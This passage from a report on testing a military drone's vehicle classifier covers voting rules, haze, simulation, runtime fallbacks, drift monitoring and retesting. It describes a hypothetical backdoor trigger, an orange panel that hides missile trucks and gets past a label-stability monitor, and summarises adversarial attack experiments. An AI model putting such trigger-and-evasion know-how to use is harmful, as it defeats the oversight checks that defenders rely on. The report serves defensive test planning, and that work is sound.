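Suppose the drone system takes five frames of each vehicle and reports the vehicle if the classifier labels it correctly in at least three. In the earlier invented example, noise at σ = 0.10 reduced accuracy from 95% to 84%. The effect on reports depends on whether the errors in the five frames are independent.

If they are, and p is the accuracy per frame, the chance of a report is:

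P(report) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the errors coincide completely, the classifier gets all five frames right or all five wrong, so the chance of a report is p.

| | Accuracy per frame | Vehicles reported, independent errors | Vehicles reported, coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Noise at σ = 0.10 | 84% | 96.8% | 84% |

Among 1,000 vehicles, the noise raises the number that go unreported from about 1 to 32 if errors are independent, and from 50 to 160 if they coincide. The accuracy test alone can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

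Real errors will usually fall somewhere between these extremes, because some vehicles are harder to recognise than others. In the earlier class-by-class figures, accuracy under noise at σ = 0.10 was 89% for nine classes and 39% for the weakest. Even if errors were otherwise independent, the system would report 98.9% of vehicles in the nine stronger classes but only 30% in the weakest, or 92% overall. Requiring three correct frames raises the share of vehicles reported when accuracy per frame is above 50% and lowers it when accuracy is below 50%.

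The type of perturbation also affects how well the voting rule corrects errors. Fresh random noise in every frame makes errors more independent, so the rule corrects many of them, but haze or a smudge on the lens affects all five frames in much the same way. A tester who adds fresh noise to each frame could make the reporting system look far more reliable than it would be with a dirty camera. Perturbing whole sequences realistically and counting the reports is safer than calculating the number of reports from per-frame accuracy.

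The stages after the report further weaken the link between sensitivity and mission outcomes. As an invented example, suppose the drone gets a usable view of 90% of the vehicles, operators pass on 90% of its reports, and 95% of those arrive in time. If these steps are independent, noise lowers the share of vehicles that lead to a timely warning from 77% to 75% when frame errors are independent, and from 73% to 65% when they coincide. Haze might also make it harder for operators to confirm a report, so multiplying the rates for each stage could underestimate the damage.

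The mission's purpose can matter more than any of these differences. Suppose the drone flies over a convoy of ten vehicles in noisy conditions, where its classifier is 84% accurate and its errors are independent from frame to frame. If the mission is to find at least one vehicle, it will almost certainly succeed. If the mission is to report all ten, the chance of success is 72%. If the errors instead coincide across the frames of each vehicle, the chance of reporting all ten falls to 17% at the same accuracy.

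### When the opponent chooses the errors

A backdoor can leave both accuracy and the average reporting rate almost unchanged. Suppose the drones pass over 10,000 vehicles in a month, and the opponent cares about hiding only five of them, which are missile trucks carrying the orange panel. If the backdoor hides all five, the reporting rate falls by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a monthly summary.

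The voting rule makes reliable backdoor triggers more effective and weak ones less effective, much as it does with ordinary errors. The system needs three correct labels from five frames to report a truck. If the panel works in 90% of frames, independently, it would hide the truck 99.1% of the time. If it works in only 30% of frames, it would hide the truck 16% of the time.

One way to give rare but serious failures enough weight is mission-based risk assessment, which the Department of Defense manual requires testers to use when deciding what to test. The agency could start by listing the possible failures and estimating how often each would occur and how much harm it would do.

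In an example with invented figures, the 10,000 vehicles come from 100 flights, 30 of them in haze that has the same effect as the noise above. If frame errors are independent, the haze causes about 92 extra missed vehicles, and if each miss causes one unit of harm, the total is 92 units. There is also a 1% chance that the classifier has a backdoor, which would hide five missile trucks and cause 1,000 units of harm for each. The expected harm from the backdoor is then 50 units. If the backdoor tests reduce that chance to 0.3%, as in the earlier example, the expected harm falls to 15 units.

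Based on these figures, the agency should work on both problems, even though haze accounts for nearly all the expected misses. Expected harm is a less reliable guide for attacks than for weather, because an opponent can save the orange panels for the most important flight. The agency should therefore also ask how bad the worst single mission could be. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because they may need different tests.

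### Simulation and live trials

Live flights are too expensive to cover every combination of haze, vehicle, altitude and attack. A Defense Science Board study that the guidebook cites recommends exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then checking the extreme ones in real tests. Engineers can test the classifier first in a purely digital simulation, next in one that includes real hardware, and then on prototypes and near-final equipment.

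Standard test designs run the system at selected conditions, on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. According to the guidebook, machine learning often violates this assumption. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but usually no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly. The classifier may work at 500 and 700 metres and still fail at 600. Testers therefore need more closely spaced conditions, as well as searches that use each result to choose the next test.

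The simulation can also be wrong. It may lack some detail of real images that the network relies on but a person would consider irrelevant. Small errors in the timing of sensor data can change the results too. The guidebook recommends running the system's actual software on its intended processors, because a substitute could hide important failures. It also reports that the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, considers simulations not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

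Live trials are the main check on these problems, but they can't measure rare failures. To estimate a mission failure rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, the agency would need about 1,100 independent simulated missions. If it flew 20 live missions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Twenty flights could still show that the simulation is wrong. Suppose it predicts that the system will report 97% of vehicles in haze, but on the live flights the system reports 170 of 200, or 85%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless a few bad flights caused most of the misses. A more likely explanation is that the simulation treats errors in successive frames as independent when they aren't. The agency should correct the simulation and check it on new flights before using it to predict anything else.

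The trials should include ordinary operators. The CDAO framework that the guidebook summarises advises against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to assess training. Ordinary operators may trust the classifier too much, or stop using it after a few obvious mistakes.

Each trial also needs a comparison without the classifier. The following figures are invented.

| | Trucks found without the classifier | Trucks found with it |
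|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | 92% |
| Haze | 75% | 70% |

In haze, operators do worse with the classifier than without it, perhaps because they accept its wrong labels instead of examining the image. A sensitivity test could show that the classifier makes more errors in haze, but not that operators would do better with it switched off.

### Switching to a fallback

A sensitive model can still be useful if the system detects when to stop relying on it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, a design that pairs the main model with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between them for each input. Among other checks, it can test whether a very small change to the input would change the main model's output, making the perturbation test part of the deployed system.

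As a hypothetical example, suppose the drone classifier labels 84 of 100 hazy images correctly. The decision module perturbs each image and switches to the alternative for 20 of them, 12 that the classifier had wrong and eight that it had right. If the alternative labels 14 of the 20 correctly, the system gets 90 right instead of 84. If it labels only eight correctly, the total stays at 84. The benefit depends on the alternative's accuracy on images that are difficult for the main model, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

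If the alternative is a human operator, testers also have to check that the person responds quickly enough and isn't too tired or distracted. The guidebook advises testing the switch itself too, since two models combined can fail in ways that neither does alone.

This design offers little protection against the orange panel. The STRIP experiments showed that a strong trigger can keep the label the same when the image changes. A decision module that checks only for unstable labels would accept "bus" as reliable and keep using the backdoored model.

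### Attacker-defender simulations

Most robustness tests count a model's errors on a fixed set of attacks. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a framework in which an attacker and a defender take turns, and either side can follow a fixed strategy or learn one. The framework measures how long the defence lasts as well as how often it fails.

In their first experiments, the attacker tried to make the defender misclassify CIFAR-10 images. In each round, the defender randomly chose one of its networks to answer, and the attacker took one PGD step using that network's gradient. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each game lasted up to 20 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds before the defender made a mistake, with 95% intervals, from 100 games for each combination.

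| Defender's networks | Rounds before a mistake |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network (ResNet-18) | 2.28 ± 0.24 |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 8.44 ± 0.89 |
| Both of these, chosen at random | 5.66 ± 0.68 |
| Three ordinary networks of different designs | 4.64 ± 0.70 |
| Three adversarially trained networks of different designs | 9.72 ± 0.86 |

Adversarial training made the single network last nearly four times as long. Adding an ordinary network to the hardened one weakened the defence, because the ordinary network was usually the first to fail. Using several designs helped only a little. Ahmed and colleagues found that gradients from different networks pointed in similar directions, so a step against one network usually helped the attack on the others too.

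The averages probably understate how long the hardened networks lasted, because they include only games the attacker won. On its own, the hardened ResNet-18 was 82.6% accurate on clean images and 51.6% accurate after a ten-step attack. It therefore still correctly classified about 62% of the images it normally got right, and some of these probably stayed correctly classified for all 20 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attacker always succeeded.

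The number of rounds does not translate directly into time on a mission. An attacker with the weights can calculate all the steps on its own computer beforehand, so eight rounds might take less than a second. But if the attacker had to test each step on the real drone, with one attempt per flight, a defence that lasted eight rounds would give the agency eight flights to notice something odd, instead of two.

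Neither the attacker nor the defender learned a strategy in these experiments, and the simulation had no vehicles, operators or mission. The published results are best read as a comparison of defences under one strong attack. A tester could make the contest more realistic by using the framework to limit the number of queries or penalise an attacker that the defender detects.

### The missing link to military results

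The experiments in the earlier sections counted wrong labels, missed people, triggered outputs or poisoned networks. None measured whether a military mission succeeded. The defence documents explain why mission outcomes matter, but they don't give a way to convert a flip rate into a chance of mission success. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the relation between model robustness and system robustness as potentially complex, and notes that measures of how well people and machines work together are still incomplete.

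Military programmes may have better unpublished evidence, but the public evidence discussed above isn't enough to tell whether a classifier with a 5% flip rate would lead to more completed missions than one with a 10% flip rate. The lower rate is probably better if both models face the same random noise and everything else is equal. But differences in how errors cluster, how operators respond or what an opponent does could easily reverse the order.

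The agency could test whether flip rate predicts mission success by putting several classifiers with different flip rates into the same drone system, flying the same simulated missions with each, and comparing their ranking by flip rate with their ranking by mission success. It would need a fair number of classifiers, because with ten, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result would apply only to missions and attacks like those in the trial.

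### Telling an attack from weather or wear

Once the drones are in service, a fall in performance may have an innocent cause. The guidebook mentions that even a dirty camera lens can make a model less effective. The pattern of errors can help an investigator find the cause, as in these suggestions for the drone system.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty or worn camera | Errors from one drone, with the same part of every frame affected | Clean or replace the camera, then photograph a standard test board |
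| Weather | Errors from every drone in the area, across many classes | Compare weather records and images from another sensor |
| Radio jamming | Missing, late or badly compressed frames | Compare the images stored on the drone with those that the ground station received |
| Software change | Errors begin on every drone that received the update | Run saved images through the old version |
| Attack on the classifier | Errors on particular vehicles, often with the same wrong label, while the rest of the frame looks normal | View the vehicle from another angle, then test the suspicious object on other images |

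Jamming is usually hostile too, but it doesn't show that anyone is trying to fool the classifier. If the drone classifies images on board, jamming the link to the ground can delay or block the labels without changing them. If the ground station classifies the images, jamming may also cause wrong labels by forcing the drone to compress the images heavily.

The patterns are clues rather than proof. An opponent can use the orange panel in fog, and a new type of truck may get the same wrong label every time because the training data didn't include it. Innocent causes are usually more common than attacks, so most suspicious patterns, like most run-time alarms, will be false alarms. The investigator should therefore first rule out simple causes, such as a dirty lens, but keep the original images in case the errors continue.

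Automatic monitoring can help with gradual changes. It usually compares recent inputs with the data developers used to build and test the model, and looks for drift, a change over time that makes the model less reliable. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that drift can come from an opponent's change of tactics as well as from changes in the surroundings. Detecting drift may require recording inputs and outputs that the mission doesn't need, so designers should plan for this early. Like the earlier monitor of daily label counts, drift monitoring is better suited to widespread changes, such as haze or a new camera, than to rare triggers.

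### Testing again after each update

A model update can invalidate earlier test results. The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria for further testing after a system enters service, and to monitor changes in its design or surroundings. Under the manual, testers should also consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware. For example, rounding the weights to save memory might leave average accuracy unchanged but change the labels the model assigns to images that were already close to a decision boundary.

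The agency doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. A reasonable plan for the drone system might be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or fine-tuned weights | All accuracy, noise, evasion and backdoor tests, plus checks on any new training data |
| Compressed or converted model | Clean accuracy, noise and evasion tests on the final hardware, and a backdoor test on the converted model |
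| New camera or image processing | Severity curves, run-time detector thresholds and a short live trial |
| New rule for combining frames | Reporting rates on recorded sequences, including attacks |
| New region or type of mission | Accuracy on local images, drift checks and mission trials |

The Department of Defense guidebook advises that these repeat tests cover worst-case as well as average performance. Running the old and new versions on the same perturbed images would show whether an update that raised average accuracy had lowered accuracy on one class.

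Frequent updates also give a test more chances to be wrong. If the agency receives a new version every month and its backdoor test has a 5% false alarm rate, the test has a 46% chance of wrongly flagging at least one clean version in a year. The agency should therefore decide in advance how to confirm a failed test, because repeating the same test until the model passes would defeat its purpose.

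A supplier that sees the results of repeated tests can also tune the model to the test set, even without receiving the images. The agency should keep some old images to compare versions, but add new secret ones for each test. In the manual, too, the independent test set is expected to grow over the life of the system.

After a new version passes, the agency could install it on a few drones first and compare their reports with those from drones flying the old version over the same area. If the new version fails, the drones need a way to return to the old one, and the manual lists this ability among the safeguards testers should support. Going back helps only if the old version doesn't have the same fault. A backdoor from poisoned images, for example, may be in every version trained on them.

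All this requires people and money long after the purchase. Test teams for most equipment shrink or close once the equipment enters service, but according to the guidebook, systems with machine learning will need theirs for as long as they are in use. The agency should therefore include retesting in the original contract, along with the right to inspect each new model and any data the supplier used to train it.
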